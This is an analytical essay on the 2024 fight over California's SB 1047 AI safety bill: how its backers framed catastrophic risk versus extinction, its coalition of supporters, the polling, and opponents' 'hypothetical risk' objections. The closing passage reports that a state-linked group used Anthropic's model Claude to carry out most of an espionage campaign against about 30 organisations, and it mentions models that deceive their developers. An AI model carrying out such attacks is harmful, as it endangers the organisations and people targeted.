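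The bill's backers did not always say more to a friendly audience. Nathan Labenz hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast for people who follow AI closely, and by late August he supported the bill. In Labenz's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, Calvin opened with the amendments and the legal standard of reasonable care, which he said included thinking about "how others might misuse your models in really bad ways". KQED's audience had heard the bill described in much the same terms.

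On 12 August, the day after the date on Wiener's letter to Lofgren, the writer Sam Harris released *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2024), a conversation with Wiener and Yoshua Bengio about AI risk and the bill. Harris's podcast has a large general audience, and Bengio had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. So while Wiener was telling Congress that existential risk was not the bill's focus, he was promoting the bill alongside one of the best-known scientists to have warned of that risk. This suggests that he was not trying to hide the connection.

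### Did the message match the backers' beliefs?

Some supporters described the bill's purpose differently. After the veto, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* that the bill would have made companies take steps to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes". He also called his own side "doomers" when he argued that the fight had proved their willingness to stand up to large technology companies.

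Others said the same while the bill was still before the legislature. Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone, who campaigned for a pause in the development of advanced AI, posted an appeal on the EA Forum on 12 August. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good and gives AI a high priority. *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047!* (Elmore and De Simone, 2024) listed "decrease existential risk" among the bill's benefits. The day before it was posted, Wiener had told Lofgren that the bill's focus was something other than existential risk.

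These posts show that many supporters hoped the bill would make extinction less likely. They are weaker evidence about the backers (Wiener and the three sponsors), because none of the backers wrote them.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund made its own appeal to much the same readers in September, while trying to persuade Newsom to sign. A staff member posted *How you can help pass important AI legislation* on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated extinction from AI for many years, with a companion post on the EA Forum. The campaign's public website also carried a version, *How to help pass crucial AI safety legislation with ten minutes of effort*. The staff member's summary of the bill followed the public one, in which developers would test for severe harms such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or biological weapons that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage.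 If the sponsor had a separate message for people who feared extinction, it would surely have used it on LessWrong.

Alexander's account is also closer to Wiener's than it first appears. When he attacked Newsom's reasons for the veto, he said the bill was motivated by "things like" somebody using AI for bioterrorism. He explained that in 2010 his movement had concentrated on runaway superintelligence because it was the only risk large enough to see from so far off, and that "smaller" existential risks, including AI-assisted bioterrorism, had since become visible. He was using "existential" broadly, since most bioterrorist attacks would come nowhere near ending humanity. So when Alexander wrote of existential catastrophe and Wiener wrote of novel pathogens, they were often thinking of the same event but differed over how bad it might get and what to call it.

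Of the backers, the Action Fund is the most likely to have had a reason that it seldom gave in public. The people behind the 2023 extinction statement presumably cared whether the bill reduced that risk. But the Center had also written about biological weapons and cyberattacks, so its staff did not have to pretend to worry about them.

The other two sponsors had come to AI through worries about corporate power and algorithmic bias. People who fear extinction want rules that apply before harm is done, and Economic Security California Action's side of the campaign had an argument for such rules that didn't depend on any view about extinction. At the town hall, Ari Kagan, whom Transformer identified as working for Economic Security Project Action, said that the bill covered an "extraordinarily narrow subset of extreme risks". Critics wanted the state to punish harmful uses of AI rather than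 regulate the models. Kagan answered that terrorism was already illegal and that this didn't stop terrorists, and that "the train has already left the station" by the time the state could jail someone.

Wiener's own beliefs are harder to determine. He probably first heard about AI risk from people who were thinking about extinction. In 2024 he said repeatedly that he was excited about AI, that he cared about tangible harms, and that he was not a doomer, and nothing he said that year contradicts that denial. His statements are equally consistent with thinking extinction possible but unlikely and with never having made up his mind, seeing no need to because the bill made sense to him either way.

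The concrete harms also worried many people who had no stake in the bill. Biden's officials had addressed weapons and cyberattacks in the executive order before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and Rice's alarm came from a career in national security. A backer who thought only about catastrophes short of extinction would have had reason enough to write most of the bill, while one who thought only about extinction might have written more about models that deceive their developers and less about the cost of damage to infrastructure.

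### Choosing an emphasis and misleading people

A campaigner for cycle lanes may care mostly about the climate but talk to shopkeepers about customers. If what she tells them is true, she is only choosing what to emphasize. She misleads them if she says the lanes won't take any parking spaces when the plan removes half of them.

By that standard, the backers' near-silence about extinction was mostly a matter of emphasis. Developers would have had to run the same tests for biological weapons whether the drafters feared a thousand deaths or eight billion. Legislators had also been told about the concern, since their own committee papers reproduced the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Alexander later wrote that his side had not adopted "any rhetoric we considered dishonest". He was not a neutral judge, but the public record on this subject mostly supports him.

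Wiener came closest to misleading anyone about extinction in his letter to Lofgren. He presented talk of doom as something opponents had attributed to the bill's supporters, and he didn't mention that one of the sponsors had organised the best-known public warning of extinction the year before. A reader who knew nothing else about the campaign would have concluded that the opponents had invented the connection.

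Wiener was plainly inaccurate on a different subject, the state's power to sue. In his letter of 1 July to Y Combinator and a16z, he wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But the bill also provided for pre-harm enforcement, the power to act against a developer before any damage had occurred. He had written in the open letter in May that the Attorney General could stop a company from developing or releasing a model that posed an imminent threat to public safety. In August, KQED reported as a key amendment that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, so it must still have had that power in July. Even after the amendment, the bill kept an exception for imminent threats. Wiener may have been thinking only of lawsuits for damages, for which his sentence would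 have been roughly right. But he wrote to investors that the state could sue only after a catastrophe, which ruled out the only power that would have been any use against extinction.

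## What did the concrete language win?

By September 2024, SB 1047's supporters included Elon Musk, the screen actors' union, two of the scientists who founded modern AI and the largest feminist organisation in the United States. Many of them repeated the campaign's examples of biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure when they explained their support. But several of them would probably have backed the bill however Senator Scott Wiener described it, and others gave reasons that had little to do with the harms the bill listed.

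### The scientists

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so they did not need concrete examples such as attacks on power grids to persuade them. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that people could misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop dangerous weapons. They added that companies were making these risks worse by building agents that act without human direction, and that AI systems were overtaking people in more and more fields. Someone who feared loss of control would give much the same description, but the four professors did not go as far as warning of extinction.

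A week later Bengio (2024) was milder still in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an op-ed for *Fortune* that Wiener's office helped to arrange. He wrote about "foreseeable risks", the $100 million threshold and the companies' existing promises. His one example of actual harm was an open-source model that people were using to make child pornography. The campaign's language seems to have affected what Hinton and Bengio wrote, but probably not which side they took.

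A letter from a larger group of academics is better evidence that the concrete language won supporters. In *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Russell, Yu and colleagues (2024) listed the harms the bill addressed and acknowledged that they were "not all in agreement about which risks are most concerning". The signers included the philosopher Toby Ord, known for his work on existential risk, Hany Farid, a specialist in faked images, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of exaggerated claims about AI. They could all sign a letter about mass harm without agreeing on how likely extinction was, and some of them would probably not have signed a letter about extinction.

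The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that you don't have to be a "Yudkowskyan doomer" to back the bill. The term refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Aaronson thought such a doomer might well find the bill irrelevant, like tissue paper in front of a tank.

People who had worked at AI companies also used the campaign's examples. More than 100 current and former employees signed a statement on 9 September that warned of "expanded access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). In August, former OpenAI staff had given the same two examples in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) and called them "critical harms", the bill's own term. The groups probably chose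 such similar examples because they had read the same briefing or the same bill. The statement and letter are therefore better evidence of how supporters had learned to talk about SB 1047 than of why each of them supported it.

### Anthropic, Musk and the former defence officials

Anthropic's position changed while the list of harms stayed almost the same. In July it told legislators that it did not support the bill as it then stood. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had also signed the extinction statement, warned of the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology, perhaps within one to three years, and did not mention extinction or loss of control. But he credited the company's change of mind to the August amendments, which had mostly softened enforcement.

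The narrow list of harms may still have helped keep Anthropic's support. Amodei urged the state to keep a "laser focus on catastrophic risks" and not to use the bill for unrelated goals. If Wiener had added deepfakes and job losses, as some critics wanted, Anthropic would have had another reason to withhold support.

Musk endorsed the bill without naming a particular danger. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* (2024) quotes his post, in which he called the bill "a tough call" and said he had argued for over 20 years that AI should be regulated like any technology that is "a potential risk to the public". The American Prospect reported that he posted this days after discussing the bill with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who also advised Musk's company xAI. His long-held views and that conversation explain his endorsement well enough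 without the bill's wording.

Wiener also cited two former defence officials when he answered OpenAI's opposition, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. They were Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. Weber had been responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, and the bill's first clause covered the same subject. The choice of harms could easily have mattered to both men, because joining a campaign about human extinction would have been a bigger step for a retired general than warning about an attack on the power grid. This is a guess about their motives, which their endorsements alone can't confirm.

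### Start-ups, unions and women's groups

The start-ups cared mostly about the threshold. The sponsors' release on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), listed Notion, Imbue and Magic.dev among the supporters. Notion, which builds office software on top of other companies' models, praised the bill for regulating a few rich developers and leaving start-ups alone. Imbue, which thought it might one day train a covered model, said the bill balanced innovation against the risks of powerful AI. Notion's reason would also have applied to a bill about extinction with the same threshold.

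SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, stayed out of the debate while the bill was before the legislature. In September it wrote to Newsom, in a letter that appeared in The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). The union described the bill's tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, then turned to harms its members had already suffered, such as deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses, which SB 1047 would not have addressed.

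The Service Employees International Union, with nearly two million members, also backed the bill, as did unions of food workers and ironworkers. The sponsors listed these unions without giving the unions' reasons. The bill didn't protect anyone's job, so the unions must have wanted something else, perhaps public safety, a check on technology companies or good relations with Wiener.

The National Organization for Women said the dangers experts warned of would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable. ParentsTogether Action (2024), which campaigns on children's online safety, wrote of "large-scale risks to society" and compared AI with social media, where parents were still "playing catch up".

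Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women, came closer than most of the scientists to warning about loss of control. It described a race to build "the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late to impose guardrails. Wiener had mostly avoided that idea in public, but it evidently didn't put Fund Her off.

### Did the new allies care about catastrophe?

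Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who opposed the bill, thought some of these allies had joined for the wrong reason. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, written for his blog Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, he said that Encode Justice had recruited more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA who knew little about catastrophic risk. He said that some even dismissed the risk, and that they supported the bill because they liked anything that "hurts AI". He feared that the AI safety movement would become "just another generic left-wing cause" and back rules on every use of AI in return for its allies' support.

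Scott Alexander likewise wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the union's letter made it sound willing to support almost any law against AI. But he thought a later open letter from Hollywood showed a more specific interest in existential risk, and he pointed out that the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who supported the bill, was a long-time effective altruist.

The later letter does count against Ball's account, because its signers already had laws protecting their own work. More than 125 actors, directors and musicians signed it on 24 September, a week after Newsom signed two bills protecting performers' likenesses. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024), they thanked him for those bills and asked him to sign SB 1047, which they said was "about protecting everyone". They might still have disliked AI in general, but that doesn't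 rule out a sincere fear of biological weapons. Ball also didn't name any of the actors who he said dismissed the danger.

The bill's opponents had different motives, as people in coalitions usually do. They included investors protecting their money and academics who wanted to study open models. Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, and so did Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who supported Trump.

Ball's objection does matter for judging the language, because someone who would support any restriction on AI would also have supported a bill about extinction. Their signature is therefore no evidence that the concrete harms persuaded anyone. His worry about the future was reasonable too. Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast had already asked publicly whether people worried about extinction should join a broader campaign covering actors, unions and disinformation. Such a campaign might have kept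 SAG-AFTRA's support, but persuading Anthropic to support it would have been much harder.

Some on the left found the concrete dangers convincing. Astral Codex Ten quotes Nathan Robinson, editor of the socialist magazine *Current Affairs*, who had preferred to concentrate on known problems rather than "purely speculative potential disasters". By the time of the SB 1047 fight, he was warning about engineered viruses and massive cyberattacks. He said using the latest AI tools had changed his mind, and didn't credit any campaign.

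### What the polls asked

The backers' favourite figure was 77 percent support, from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned. Respondents read that companies building the "next generation of most powerful AI systems" would have to test them before release. If a system could cause "catastrophic harm to society", the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. The examples of such harm were biological weapons, a shutdown of the power grid and disruption of the financial system. Respondents read nothing about costs or arguments against the proposal, and few people would object to reasonable safeguards against biological weapons.

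Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice used the same three examples, almost word for word, when he responded to the veto in September. The sponsors had found wording that worked, but the survey can't be why Wiener chose those harms, because Binder's interviewers began their calls in May, more than three months after he introduced the bill.

The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, presented both sides' arguments. Respondents read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents accused them of "fear mongering" and expected red tape to drive companies out of California. Of the respondents, 59 percent supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. When they judged parts of the bill separately, 74 percent supported safety measures against "hazardous capabilities", but only 53 percent supported the planned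 Frontier Model Division, one of the less popular parts, which Wiener dropped in August.

Rosenblatt (2024) conducted the opponents' survey, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, for the California Chamber of Commerce while the Division was still in the bill. Respondents first read that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new agency to determine "how AI models can be developed", that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave. The question gave no reason for the bill and mentioned no danger from AI. In response, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it.

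Wiener told The American Prospect that this was the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen. The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill. It was right about the new agency, but a company that can spend $100 million training one model isn't a small start-up.

After complaints about the earlier polls, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new set of questions with Ball. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, respondents read about the bill's audits, its new state board and the Attorney General's power to sue. They also read that opponents feared "centralization of power" and damage to open-source AI, and that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. In response, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. The lead narrowed to 54 to 28 on a question that gave fuller arguments, and to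 48 to 33 on one that named prominent people on each side.

| Dates in 2024 | Source | Sample and margin of error | Harms named | Arguments given | Support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely voters, ±3.5 points | Biological weapons; attacks on the grid and financial system | For only | 77% support |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians, ±5.2 | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Both sides | 59% / 20% |
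| 9–12 August | Rosenblatt, for the Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely voters, ±3.1 | None | Against only | 28% / 46% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Ball | 1,018 likely voters, ±3.5 | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Both sides | 62% / 25% |

Support was 34 points higher in the joint poll than in the Chamber's, taken only five weeks earlier. The gap shows how much a question's wording can change support for an unfamiliar bill. It doesn't measure the effect of naming weapons, because the Chamber's question also mentioned fines and bureaucrats and left out the case in favour. The Binder and joint questions both named biological weapons, so the 15-point difference between them probably came mostly from the opposing arguments.

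A university poll suggests that the bill's backers may not have needed to mention weapons to win public support. USC's *State poll* (2024) surveyed 1,685 likely voters between 12 and 25 September and found 56.9 percent in favour and 14.7 percent against. The announcement described SB 1047 only as a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to adopt "safety measures". If respondents saw a similar description, a majority supported the bill without hearing about any particular catastrophe.

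None of the four questions in the table mentioned extinction. Even AIPI, whose aims include reducing "the risk of extinction", asked voters about cyberattacks and biological weapons. These polls therefore can't show whether talk of extinction would have reduced support for the bill. Finding out would take an experiment in which similar groups of people received different descriptions of it.

### What else could explain the support?

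Voters already distrusted technology companies. In the David Binder Research survey, 66 percent did not trust them to pay enough attention to safety, and 25 percent did. A national YouGov poll in September found that 80 percent of voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047 and AI Safety* (2024) quotes Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, who explained the result by saying that the public "doesn't trust Big Tech to regulate themselves". Such distrust would help almost any bill that put duties on AI companies, whatever harms it listed.

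Democrats held more than three quarters of the seats in each house of the legislature, and Wiener, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Budget Committee. The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously in May, before Anthropic, Musk or the actors took a public position, and opposition in that chamber grew even as the definition of harm became clearer. Wiener told KQED that he had made the late amendments largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, because the state had a large budget deficit. A new regulator would have cost money whatever dangers it was meant to prevent.

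Nobody can separate these causes properly with only one bill, because California never held a second vote on the same text after a campaign about extinction. SB 1047 does show that a bill about mass-casualty harms could attract both people who feared extinction and people who had never thought about it, but not that the same coalition would have refused a blunter message. The final decision also belonged to one person, Governor Gavin Newsom, who told the Los Angeles Times that with bills like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

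The threshold that reassured Notion became one of Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that such a limit could give the public a false sense of security. But in a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve. Wiener had spent the year describing a catastrophe that a cautious politician could acknowledge in an official letter, and Newsom did so even as he vetoed the bill.

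## Why did opponents still call the danger hypothetical?

Throughout the summer of 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener denied that SB 1047 was about science fiction, but opponents kept saying it was. Some distrusted the bill's backers. Some doubted that AI would help anyone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. Others wanted legislators to deal first with the harms AI was already causing. Wiener mostly denied that the bill was about extinction and killer robots, which did little to answer any of these critics.

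### The sponsors' funders

In response to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism (EA), Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, wrote on social media, "EA just doing EA things" (Goldman, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, 2024). Some of the groups listed had received money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

The libertarian magazine Reason made the same complaint in August. Its article *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* traced the bill to a movement financed by Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, funded the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. According to the article, legislators had heard only one side because academics and companies had seen little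 reason to lobby before the bill appeared. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a post in the newsletter From the New World, blamed "unscientific Doomer billionaires" for paying the salaries of one of the bill's sponsors.

The Center did have that funder and had made that statement, and opponents could reasonably find both relevant. People who help write one law often help write the next, so it made sense to ask what the sponsors wanted in the long run. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told 80,000 Hours that many opponents cared less about the bill's details than about where it might lead. They feared it was a first step towards shutting down AI development, or that other states would copy it. After the veto, Scott Alexander wrote of existential catastrophes in Astral Codex Ten, which must have confirmed some of their suspicions.

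But a sponsor's funding does not affect whether a model can help someone grow a virus. Some supporters also backed the bill for reasons unrelated to extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, replied that the bill was about national security, especially protecting critical infrastructure. He added that venture capitalists would probably oppose it "irrespective of its content", which likewise dismissed the investors' objections because of who was making them.

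Better wording could not have won these critics over. Wiener, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action and Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice all told the journalist Garrison Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophe than on extinction (*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024), but critics who already distrusted their motives had no reason to believe them. Amendments didn't help much either. The post in From the New World conceded that the August changes had "genuinely improved" the bill in some ways, then accused Wiener of holding them back until August to control the story.

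### Were the weapons themselves speculative?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared computing's highest prize with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he disagreed with both about the bill. Calvin said that LeCun had called much of the risk it addressed science fiction. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* described his position more narrowly: he thought that fears of an existential threat were premature and might harm open research. Someone could hold that view and still worry about AI-assisted bioterrorism. LeCun also predicted that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models and that AI start-ups would "just die".

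Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who once led Google's AI research, told KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology" when it should have regulated "concrete risks of actual applications". He compared AI models to electric motors, which have far more good uses than bad ones. On this view, a model's danger is hypothetical until someone puts the model to a particular use, and the law should punish the bad uses.

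Wiener answered in an interview with Frazier and colleagues on the Lawfare podcast that the state could do both. He said that using AI to do something terrible should be illegal, and that developers should also design their models to be less likely to shut down the grid if they reasonably could. He added that the people who told him to regulate applications were also fighting the bills that did. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported SB 1047, argued in his newsletter thezvi that punishing bad uses would fail against the worst dangers. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't control what anyone does with them, and terrorists and hostile states don't obey rules on permitted uses.

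Ng's comparison works well for most uses of AI, but less well for the few in which a single successful attempt could kill thousands, because punishing the culprit afterwards doesn't help the victims.

The best evidence for the sceptics in 2024 was that existing models weren't very dangerous. Calvin himself told 80,000 Hours that GPT-4 did not give criminals a big step up. In a passage that TIME quoted, four professors, including Hinton and Bengio, called the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify testing, but this was a forecast. Calvin argued that SB 1047 had taken a year to get through the legislature, and that a state that waited for unmistakable proof would act too late. The tests would also have produced some of the evidence the sceptics wanted.

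Wiener's own reply after the veto was weaker. In KQED's *California Blinks*, he said the harms in the bill were "not science fiction at all" because people were already trying to cause them. Criminals and hostile governments do attack power grids, but the sceptics were asking whether AI would make such attacks much easier. The fact that people already attempt them doesn't answer that question.

### What Andreessen Horowitz wrote

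Andreessen Horowitz was perhaps the bill's loudest opponent, but it didn't call the harms science fiction in its formal letter to Wiener, which its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, signed on 2 August. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called Wiener's aim of protecting Californians "laudable" but argued that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already made it a crime to create biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. Most of the other objections were about cost, vague wording, open-source models and the Constitution.

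Arguing that these harms are already crimes is different from arguing that they are imaginary. Laws against building a weapon also may not apply to a developer that carelessly releases a dangerous model, because the developer has not itself built a weapon.

The letter came closest to calling the danger science fiction in a passage on perjury. The bill then required company officers to certify how much harm a model might do. Ramaswamy warned that they could face prosecution for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood", so their lawyers would tell them to list every disaster they could think of, which would make the certificates useless. Wiener removed the perjury rule later that month.

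OpenAI also opposed the bill while accepting that the danger was serious. According to Lovely, the company told Wiener that serious AI risks were national security matters that the federal government should regulate. So two of the most powerful opponents did not rely on the claim that the harms were fictional.

Some of the circulating quotations were also less clear than they looked. The article in Reason quoted the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who said it "almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this". He was talking about the bill's existence, and he went on to ask for a narrower one on "specific near-term harms".

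### Present harms first

Many critics shared Stanley's preference. Representative Zoe Lofgren had complained to Wiener that the bill neglected "demonstrable" risks such as deepfakes and discrimination. Ng told Goldman that he would love to see rules against nonconsensual deepfake pornography. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI start-up, wanted to talk about autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and criminals who clone "your mom's voice" to steal five thousand dollars.

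Probably the most reasonable complaint was that legislators have limited time, and deepfakes and voice scams already had victims who could testify. Legislators can also check whether a law against deepfakes works by counting cases before and after, but if they pass a law against AI-assisted pandemics and no pandemic follows, nobody can tell whether the law helped. Critics could make this argument while accepting that the weapons scenarios were possible.

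"You can't do everything in one bill," Wiener told Goldman, pointing to the other AI bills before the legislature. The record mostly supports him. Newsom signed 17 AI bills that year, according to KQED's report on the veto, including several on deepfakes and election deception, so SB 1047 evidently didn't keep them from passing. But the nine bills Wiener listed for Lofgren included none on job losses or environmental damage, two of the five risks she had named, and the main bill on discrimination by automated systems died in the legislature.

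### Fearing liability for the impossible

Wiener complained to Piper that some opponents called the dangers science fiction and still feared liability for them. If a catastrophe can't happen, nobody will sue over one, so a company that fears such a lawsuit must think a catastrophe is possible. Lovely made the related point that technology boosters found it hard to argue both that AI would matter as much as the industrial revolution and that it could never cause a catastrophe.

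Calvin used the argument to promote the bill. He told 80,000 Hours that if companies tested for the risks, found nothing and released models that did no harm, then "you're good".

The argument works against anyone who held both positions, but it is hard to find a prominent opponent who did. Andreessen Horowitz complained about liability without calling the harms unreal. So did the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), in a letter sent to Newsom on 6 September on behalf of a business coalition. The coalition agreed that regulatory efforts to promote AI safety were "critical" but objected to "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". It was wrong about culpability, because the final bill required only reasonable care, but it didn't contradict itself. LeCun did call the risks science fiction, but his main fear was for open-source AI. Wiener was largely combining the views of different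 people.

Even opponents who were certain that no catastrophe would ever happen had reasons to dislike the bill. Developers would have to pay for tests, records and a yearly audit whether or not their models were dangerous, an objection Luisa Rodriguez had raised with Calvin. Calvin estimated the expense at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, a rough guess based on conversations with people who knew the work. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, that would be $10 million to $90 million. Companies that already ran such tests would have had smaller added costs.

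The cost of legal uncertainty is harder to estimate. A company may fear that a court will blame it wrongly, or that the Attorney General will see an imminent threat where its own engineers see none. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the industry had no standard tests for AI safety, so a developer couldn't be sure it had done enough. If Meta's lawyers couldn't say whether a new model's safeguards were reasonable, Meta might decide not to publish it, and start-ups that would have built on it would lose out even if the model was harmless. Calvin accepted that people raised this objection in good faith, but he thought a company shouldn't publish a model that could easily be used to cause a catastrophe and then deny all responsibility.

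In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, John Bailey (2024) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that slowing AI because of "hypothetical risks" could hold back drug discovery and treatments for rare diseases, and that people might die as a result. He did not estimate how much SB 1047 would have slowed this work. If the bill had raised training costs by a few percent, the effect would probably have been small.

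Wiener also told Piper that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under his bill. He said he had never heard a rebuttal. Ramaswamy offered one a few weeks later, writing that most software comes with a contract and that California courts often won't let customers bring negligence claims for purely financial losses the contract covers. This helps a developer against its own customers, but it wouldn't help much against strangers injured in a blackout, who never signed anything. Wiener was therefore probably right about lawsuits after a catastrophe, but the bill would still have added new duties and penalties.

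Some of the fear came from mistakes about what the bill said. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed four things that opponents had misdescribed: how certain developers had to be that a model was safe, what counted as perjury, what the shutdown rule covered and which developers the bill applied to.

Mowshowitz looked for evidence of the bill's cost in share prices. On 17 September, after Newsom publicly criticised the bill, the odds of it becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket. Mowshowitz reasoned in thezvi that if investors had expected the bill to cripple the industry, the shares of companies such as Nvidia should have jumped. They barely moved, either then or on the first trading day after the veto. This is decent evidence that investors didn't expect the bill to be disastrous for the largest companies. It shows little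 about start-ups, which mostly have no traded shares, and a few million dollars in testing costs would be too small to affect Nvidia's share price noticeably.

### Newsom's "demonstrable" risks

Newsom made those remarks at Dreamforce, a Salesforce conference, where he was on stage with the software company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Newsom said that he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) quotes him as saying "I can't solve for everything" and asking "What can we solve for?" He worried about a "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he said California dominated AI,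 "and I don't want to lose that".

He seemed to have adopted the critics' vocabulary, but he never called biological weapons or attacks on the grid hypothetical risks. In the same conversation, he spoke of a "deep sense of responsibility" to address "more extreme concerns". He thought many people shared those concerns, including AI's strongest promoters.

Newsom didn't use the word "hypothetical" in his veto message of 29 September. He described the bill's purpose as preventing "catastrophic harm" and treated that as a legitimate concern, as he had at Dreamforce. He adopted some of the opponents' objections and rejected or ignored others.

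| Objection | Who had made it | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsors' funding and beliefs discredit the bill | Tan, Reason, From the New World | Not mentioned |
| The evidence is too thin | Lofgren, Ng | Partly adopted: rules need "empirical evidence and science" |
| Present harms should come first | Lofgren, Ng, Jeffries | Partly adopted: he praised bills on "specific, known risks" |
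| The law should regulate uses, not models | Ng | Mostly adopted: the bill ignored whether a system worked in a "high-risk" setting |
| Liability would be too heavy | Andreessen Horowitz, Chamber of Commerce | Not mentioned |
| This is a job for Washington | OpenAI, Lofgren | Rejected: a California-only approach "may well be warranted" |

Newsom's demand for evidence was milder than Lofgren's. She had asked for harms that had already appeared, while he wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of where AI systems' abilities were heading. Tests showing that models were getting steadily better at virology would count towards that, even if nobody had yet released a virus. In his veto message, he also listed "threats to critical infrastructure" among the "current, rapidly evolving risks" that other bills addressed. He was therefore treating attacks on infrastructure, one of Wiener's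 main examples all year, as a present danger.

Many supporters thought Newsom's stated reasons were a pretext. Mowshowitz pointed out in thezvi that Newsom had worried in mid-September about the bill's effect on small developers, then complained less than two weeks later that it left small models out. Covering those models would have frightened small developers more. Mowshowitz suspected the real reason was industry lobbying or presidential ambition. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, was more charitable. He told KQED that Newsom couldn't predict what the bill would do, and that a veto may have seemed safer. Newsom did not publicly justify the veto by calling the catastrophes imaginary.

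### The weapons and cyberattacks since the veto

The cyberattack scenario began to look less speculative soon after Newsom vetoed the bill. In November 2024 Google reported, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and web browsers. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. Google wanted the flaw fixed, but an attacker could use the same skill.

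A year later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an attack on real targets. Hackers had used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company believed the hackers worked for the Chinese state and estimated that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

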